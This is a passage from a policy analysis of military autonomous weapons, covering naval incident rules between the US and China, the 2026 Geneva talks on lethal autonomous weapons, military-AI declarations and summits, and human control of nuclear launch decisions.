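On ordinary patrols *p* is close to 1, so even a selfish navy should keep its word. When war seems likely *p* falls, and a navy may decide it has no future cooperation to protect. The calculation also assumes that violations are noticed quickly. If they are not, *p* has to be higher for a selfish navy to comply.

Some confidence-building measures survive very bad relations. Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine. This is encouraging, but the two countries were not fighting each other, and the notices were close to self-enforcing because Russia had its own reasons not to let a missile test look like an attack. Shoker and colleagues also note that a state can revoke a confidence-building measure to protest something its rival has done, so an unrelated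 dispute may end even a useful rule.

### Chinese views on inspection and trust

China accepts foreign inspections in some fields. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member, according to *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper by China's State Council Information Office. China also supports adding compliance checks to the Biological Weapons Convention.

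China is much more guarded about its own nuclear forces. The white paper describes nuclear transparency as voluntary and says each country should practice it according to its own conditions. It calls openness about intentions and policies the most useful kind at present, and cites China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. This fits an older pattern described in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019), which argues that China has historically valued broad declarations, rules of behavior and self-restraint, while the United States has preferred numerical limits and detailed checks.

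Inspection may help the stronger side more, because a country with few weapons can protect them by hiding them, and an inspector might reveal where they are. In *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification*, a review of public sources, CNAS cites Zhao (2022) in reporting that this view is common in China. It adds that some Chinese experts believe the United States misused inspections to open up Soviet society. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, the scholar Wu thinks China may emphasize secrecy less and reassurance more as it grows more confident that its arsenal could survive an attack.

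Trust is the other difficulty. CNAS reports that China tends to want mutual trust before it cooperates on checking compliance, while Western governments usually hope that checks will create trust. Official Chinese statements are not entirely consistent on this. In a submission to the United Nations, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) wrote that effective checks make compliance with nuclear disarmament treaties more credible, and that discussing such checks helps nuclear powers trust each other. However, discussing checks is a much smaller step than admitting foreign inspectors.

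Trust may also depend on matters unrelated to drones. Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, describes a March 2025 panel at which China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called for more trust and also complained about American limits on exports of advanced chips. Naval officers negotiating passing distances have no power to lift those limits. Marijan argues that trust is both a condition for rules and a result of keeping them, which is a good reason to start with small steps. Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that China and the United States have a special responsibility to govern military AI, but that their rivalry hinders genuine dialogue.

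On autonomous weapons, the white paper says that all relevant systems must stay under human control to prevent unauthorized actions, but it does not explain how another country could check this. It also describes China's defense policy as "striking only after being attacked," which sounds like a national version of the shoot-second rule. Both promises concern things a rival cannot observe. The Chinese scholars Ding and Jiang (2025) make the same complaint about the United States in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, arguing that American military AI makes arsenals more opaque and harder to control. They want China to strengthen its own AI forces while promoting international rules and looking for common ground with Washington.

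Rules about visible conduct seem the most promising for an agreement with China because they need no inspectors on Chinese bases and resemble the behavioral rules China has traditionally preferred. They would not stop Chinese crews from deliberately harassing American drones near the coast, but they would make it easier to tell harassment from an accident.

### Should one state act alone?

A state can gain by acting alone when, as in the passing game, each side does best by matching the other. If the United States announces that its drone boats always turn right, China's best response is to turn right too, even if it trusts nothing else Washington says. Chinese crews can also easily check the announcement by watching which way the boats turn. CNAS adds that whoever first frames a new problem often shapes the rules that follow. If a few important countries treat a rule as best practice, others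 may adopt it to avoid looking irresponsible.

In the hidden-weapons game, disarming alone is a mistake. If A disarms its drones and B does not, A gets 0 instead of 1, while B gets 4. A has also given away something it could have traded for a promise from B, in this case China. A could keep the right to rearm at any time, as CNAS recommends for its proposed declaration, but A's own promise would then reassure China less.

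An American declaration could also fail politically. Zhu and Su (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向*, a Tsinghua report on AI governance, write that the United States and Europe treat nonbinding "soft rules" as a way to gain an advantage. The 2025 white paper rejects replacing universal rules with rules made by blocs of countries. The CNAS plan starts with a declaration coordinated with American allies and partners, which China could easily see as a bloc rule. Basing the declaration on the 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea would help, because China's navy has already accepted the Code. The United States would also have to keep its promises. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a country whose actions contradict its declared principles damages its own credibility and the principles.

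The United States could therefore announce passing rules, lights and radio frequencies now, and leave limits on armed drones for negotiation. The case for declaring that its drones will not shoot first is less clear. The United States would give up little if the declaration covered only cheap drones on peacetime patrol, and some clashes would be prevented if the drones followed it. But China could not check that they did, so the United States should expect the declaration to reduce mistaken shots by its own drones, but not to bring much restraint from China.

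## What have governments agreed to so far?

Rival governments have no publicly known agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons. The naval agreements between the United States and China mostly assume that ships and aircraft have crews, and neither government seems to have adopted CNAS's proposals to extend them. Governments have agreed to continue talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, and many have endorsed voluntary principles on military AI. The United States and China have also affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

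### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

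A group of government experts will do the drafting in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the parties put off deciding whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They avoided the word "negotiate" because some countries objected to it, conference president Julien Thöni explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

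The main proposals differed over how long the talks should last and whether the result should be binding. The table draws on The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) and on Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

| Who proposed it | Length of the talks | Would the result be binding? |
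|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Yes |
| The chair of the conference | Two years | Yes |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Five years | No |
| **What the conference adopted** | **Two years** | **Left open** |

The United States argues that existing law governs these weapons and that guidelines would be enough. Although it got less time than it wanted, it made no substantive concession, because it can still block a binding text in 2028.

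Russia took a similar view of the law. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Russian objections on the last night ended the attempt to get a mandate for a binding treaty, according to *Bot Mutiny*. Russia would still accept more talks in Geneva, and its delegate called the convention the best possible forum for them.

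China's position is less clear. At the same September meeting it welcomed the experts' work and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate," which committed it to very little. It could also support a ban on the weapons it called unacceptable in 2022 without giving up any drone it is likely to want.

Most of the other parties want binding rules, but published counts of their support measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Halfway through the conference, the group had recorded 98 countries that supported negotiating one or were open to doing so. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that more than 70 countries had accepted the experts' draft as a basis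 for negotiations by September, up from 42 a year earlier. Stop Killer Robots (2026) found that 66 of these were parties to the convention, or just over half of its members.

Even fewer states backed a strict timetable. In October, 50 states led by Ireland called for experts to negotiate for 25 days during 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). France and Germany joined this call, although they also supported the compromise that left the legal form open. Britain did not join.

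Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it favorably or unfavorably. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026. The new mandate improves on open-ended discussion because it requires a text by a set date. The experts could still produce a non-binding document, or none at all.

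### What the experts' text contains

The drafting will probably start from elements that the experts adopted by consensus on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. They include the first description of a lethal autonomous weapon that all these governments have accepted. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the description, which covers weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

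The Geneva definition depends on what a system can do, while the US directive can classify the same drone differently depending on its operator's role. An Altius drone that could complete an attack alone would apparently meet the Geneva definition even if its operator had orders to approve every shot.

The experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, also clarified in a session transcribed by the United Nations that a "specific group" of targets means one that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it picks the individual objects, the weapon counts as autonomous. The drones in the earlier example, sent after a tank formation that scatters before they arrive, seem to fit this description once they start searching for any tank in the area. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia would also seem to fit if the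 Ukrainian investigators are right that its software picked out propane tanks by itself.

Sari thinks the words "operating together" leave unclear what counts as part of a weapon. In a military network, one aircraft may detect a target, a program elsewhere may select it, and a third machine may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to settle the question in advance. He warns that states might have to review sensors and software that are not weapons by themselves. But the broad wording may also cover command programs that direct simple drones, and Bondar and Mande want the US directive to cover such programs.

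The experts' drafts include most of the deployment limits discussed earlier, though without numbers. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of December 18, 2025, contains these measures:

- States should limit the kinds of target a weapon may attack, how long and where it operates, and how many engagements it may carry out by itself.
- The weapon should operate within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.
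- It should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, including through learning during the mission.
- People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.
- States should test it, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators.

A munition that nobody can recall could meet the fourth measure if it disarmed itself after three hours. The draft sets no maximum for the hours, the area or the number of engagements, so a state could let a weapon operate across a whole sea for a month and still say that it had set limits.

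The version before the experts in the final week still had restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But the text was also weakened that week. A transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that In den Bosch removed a paragraph after some delegations objected to the word "shall," which sounded like treaty language. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing and other issues. In the December draft, the corresponding paragraph restricted making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that could not be used lawfully. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute.

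Some governments accepted the text only because it does not bind them. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

### Rules for war rather than for patrols

The text is mainly about protecting civilians and obeying the law of war, which applies during armed conflict. Side events at the September session had the same focus. The four workshops listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, all used scenarios from wars between or within states. An encounter between two drone boats on peacetime patrol is a different problem because it happens outside armed conflict.

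The December draft mentions "unintended engagements," the same term as in the US directive, and tells states to reduce the risk with understandable controls, guidance and training. These measures are useful and might have helped the Patriot crews in 2003. But the draft does not provide for passing distances, warning signals, notice of deployments or a hotline. It calls on states to use their own internal procedures to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war, so a government whose patrol boat had been sunk by another state would not necessarily learn anything from the investigation.

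Some of the limits could still prevent clashes. A cap on how many shots each drone can fire would limit the damage from a software fault that the drones share, whether the cap comes from a humanitarian treaty or a navy's own orders. Restricting targets to military objects helps less. It protects fishing boats, but a rival's warship is a military object, so the rule would not stop a drone from attacking one after misreading what its crew was doing.

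*AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes how recent UN discussions have added a forum on military AI more broadly, alongside the convention. Because this forum is not limited to the law of war, it could in principle take up accidental clashes between rivals. But it would include far more governments than an agreement on, say, the Taiwan Strait needs.

### The 2023 Political Declaration

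The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. The declaration is not legally binding and covers military AI in general, including software used only to advise commanders.

Two of the declaration's ten measures bear most directly on accidents. Under one, states should rigorously test military AI for well-defined uses and throughout its life, and if the software keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features still work. Under the other, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Other measures call for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses and for training that makes operators less likely to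 trust the software blindly.

Much of the declaration resembles the US directive, so the United States could endorse it without changing its practice much. Like the directive, the declaration sets no maximum failure rate for weapons. It mentions an off switch only as an example of a safeguard, so a state could argue that a time limit serves the same purpose on a munition that jamming has cut off from its operators.

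States that had endorsed the declaration met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups to put its measures into practice. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. The declaration can therefore help allies use similar standards, but no two rivals whose drones are most likely to clash have both endorsed it.

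President Trump's administration does not seem to have formally renounced the declaration, but there is little public sign that it is continuing the work. Its June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security overlaps with the declaration on testing and control, even if U.S. officials do not mention the declaration. In the same memorandum, the administration also demands faster deployment. A foreign government would have trouble predicting whether the administration would put testing or speed first when a test was about to delay a weapon.

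### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the responsible military use of AI. The documents agreed at them have become more detailed, but support from the largest powers has shrunk.

| Summit | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "Blueprint for Action" with principles on testing, oversight and human control | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
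| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | A declaration with further principles | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

About 60 countries supported the Seoul document. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but does not want to restrict itself while its rivals move ahead. The hidden-weapons game in the previous section has the same structure.

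The comparison is reasonable for limits on what a military may build or use. It fits some other measures in these documents less well, since a country that tests its drones properly also protects its own sailors. The Seoul document encouraged confidence-building measures but did not specify any that two navies could adopt. Perhaps a narrower summit document that set a standard signal for uncrewed boats, and little else, would attract more of the countries that matter.

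### Human control of nuclear weapons

Rivals have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

China had declined to endorse the Seoul document two months before it agreed to the one-sentence statement with Washington. The Seoul document was a long text meant for dozens of governments, and it contained a similar promise about nuclear weapons. China may have objected to other parts of it, or preferred to deal with Washington directly.

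The promise was probably easy to make. The United States, Britain and France had already said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of nuclear use, and no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. This makes the promise more likely to last, but also means it may have changed very little.

The promise doesn't cover the software leaders use to learn what is happening. In Petrov's case in 1983, the danger came from a false warning. If a president decides to launch because a program wrongly reported an attack with 99 percent confidence, a human has still controlled the decision. It also doesn't cover conventional drones that find or threaten a rival's nuclear forces. A Chinese commander who sees American underwater drones following a missile submarine may fear that an attack is starting, even though no machine has any authority over a nuclear weapon.

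The two governments seem to have done little together since the statement, and each has continued on its own. Neither has publicized an agreement that turns the statement into procedures, such as a shared description of what "human control" requires. In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the principle that a president's nuclear orders require positive human action. The Senate committee's 2026 draft of the defense bill would go further and forbid using AI to make the launch decision. Russia, the other large nuclear power, has made no comparable joint statement with the United States.

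The proposed ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft would be a natural next step, since it would keep a lost or hacked drone from carrying a warhead. Russia would be the main obstacle to making the ban universal. Its Poseidon is a very large, uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, and President Putin announced a test of it in October 2025. Horowitz and Scharre's version of the ban covers only craft that can return from a mission, so it might not apply to Poseidon. The 2024 CNAS plan avoids the problem because it involves only the United States and China, and neither is known to have such a weapon in service.

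### The argument over automatic retaliation

Some strategists think a machine should be able to retaliate if a surprise attack kills a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. In the usual account, officials had to switch it on during a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions. If it found them and could not reach the high command, it gave a few officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch, so people still made the final decision.

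Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defense scholars, argued in 2019 that the United States should consider an automatic system too. They worried that fast or stealthy missiles could leave a president too little time to decide. An enemy that believes it can destroy the leadership before the leadership responds may be tempted to try, and a guaranteed response removes that temptation.

Another, less obvious argument for Perimeter is that it may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow an attack can wait when a warning arrives. Without that assurance, he may feel that he has to launch before the incoming missiles destroy his own.

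The trouble is that the system must almost never be wrong. Suppose that the yearly chance of a surprise attack on a country's leaders is 1 in 2,000, and that automatic retaliation would halve it. The system then prevents about one attack in 4,000 years. If an accidental launch would be just as disastrous, the system is worth having only if its chance of a false launch is below 1 in 4,000 a year. These numbers are invented, but the problem of proof is real. Using the rule for clean test records from earlier, engineers would need

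3 / (1/4,000) = 12,000

years of operation without a false launch to show this with 95 percent confidence. They could get other evidence from simulations and from testing the parts, but they can't simulate every way in which a real crisis might look like a nuclear attack.

Countries can also protect their ability to retaliate without automating the decision. Missile submarines are very hard to find, so some would probably survive a first strike. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander opens the letter after the attack and does not need to act within minutes. For a country that has such submarines, this seems clearly better than automation. The case for automation is stronger for a country with a small arsenal on land and a powerful enemy nearby, but such a country is also likely to have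 poor warning systems.

### A treaty or rules of the road?

Supporters of a treaty often worry about different dangers than supporters of rules of the road. Treaty supporters worry mostly about civilians, soldiers and the morality of machines that kill. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. This would allow attacks on a tank but presumably not on a civilian truck that an army was using. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants to prohibit systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

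Türk's second prohibition would also help prevent accidental clashes, because an unpredictable weapon is dangerous to everyone near it. The ban on targeting people should prevent some of the worst incidents, but it would not cover a drone that attacks a crewed patrol boat, because the drone's target is an object, even though the attack kills the sailors aboard.

Treaty supporters have a good precedent in the convention. In 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and the United States, China and Russia all later joined the ban. Supporters add that binding rules can influence even countries that never sign, by making a weapon disreputable, and that voluntary rules are easy to drop when a government changes. The American refusal to sign at A Coruña fits that last argument. Supporters also fear that rules of the road would make autonomous weapons seem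 acceptable, and that militaries will soon have too many to give up.

If consensus keeps failing in Geneva, treaty supporters can negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this for the bans on antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the largest military powers. The mine ban greatly reduced the use and trade of mines. But in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave it because they thought they might need the mines. Autonomous weapons are likely to be more useful than mines or blinding lasers, so governments would have a stronger reason to leave a ban on them.

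Those who prefer rules of the road point out that the United States and Russia have just blocked a mandate for binding rules. They would rather have a modest agreement that the owners of the weapons accept. Two navies can agree that all uncrewed boats will pass at a certain distance without defining an autonomous weapon, and each can check compliance on radar. American and Soviet officers wrote their 1972 agreement in two nine-day sessions, whereas the Geneva experts met for 30 days just to produce elements of a text that may never bind anyone. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the two navies were discussing one narrow problem and Geneva has 128 governments, but that difference is also part of the argument for starting small.

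Five years after CNAS first proposed an incidents agreement, no governments have made one. The United States apparently has not even made the unilateral declaration that Shugart expected to require little of it. Bad relations between Washington and Beijing may be part of the reason, but supporters of a treaty face the same problem. The claim that an incidents agreement is "more attainable" than a treaty is therefore a prediction, based mainly on the Cold War, and the record since 2021 does little to support it.

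Governments could pursue both the treaty and the rules of the road. The treaty would protect people in wars and the rules would cover encounters in peacetime, so an agreement on one need not delay the other. But diplomats have limited time, and a government that wants no binding rules can point to voluntary ones as a reason to stop negotiating. Keeping the two sets of talks separate would therefore help. The US and Chinese navies could discuss distances and signals in their existing talks without waiting for the treaty negotiations in Geneva.

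To prevent an accidental clash near Taiwan, rules of the road are more worth pursuing than a treaty along the lines of the current Geneva text. They address the encounter itself, they need only two governments, and each side gains from following many of them. Under such a treaty, a Chinese captain would still have the same unanswered questions about an approaching American drone boat. The treaty is the better choice for protecting civilians in a war like the one in Ukraine, because a rule about passing distances would not have protected the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia.
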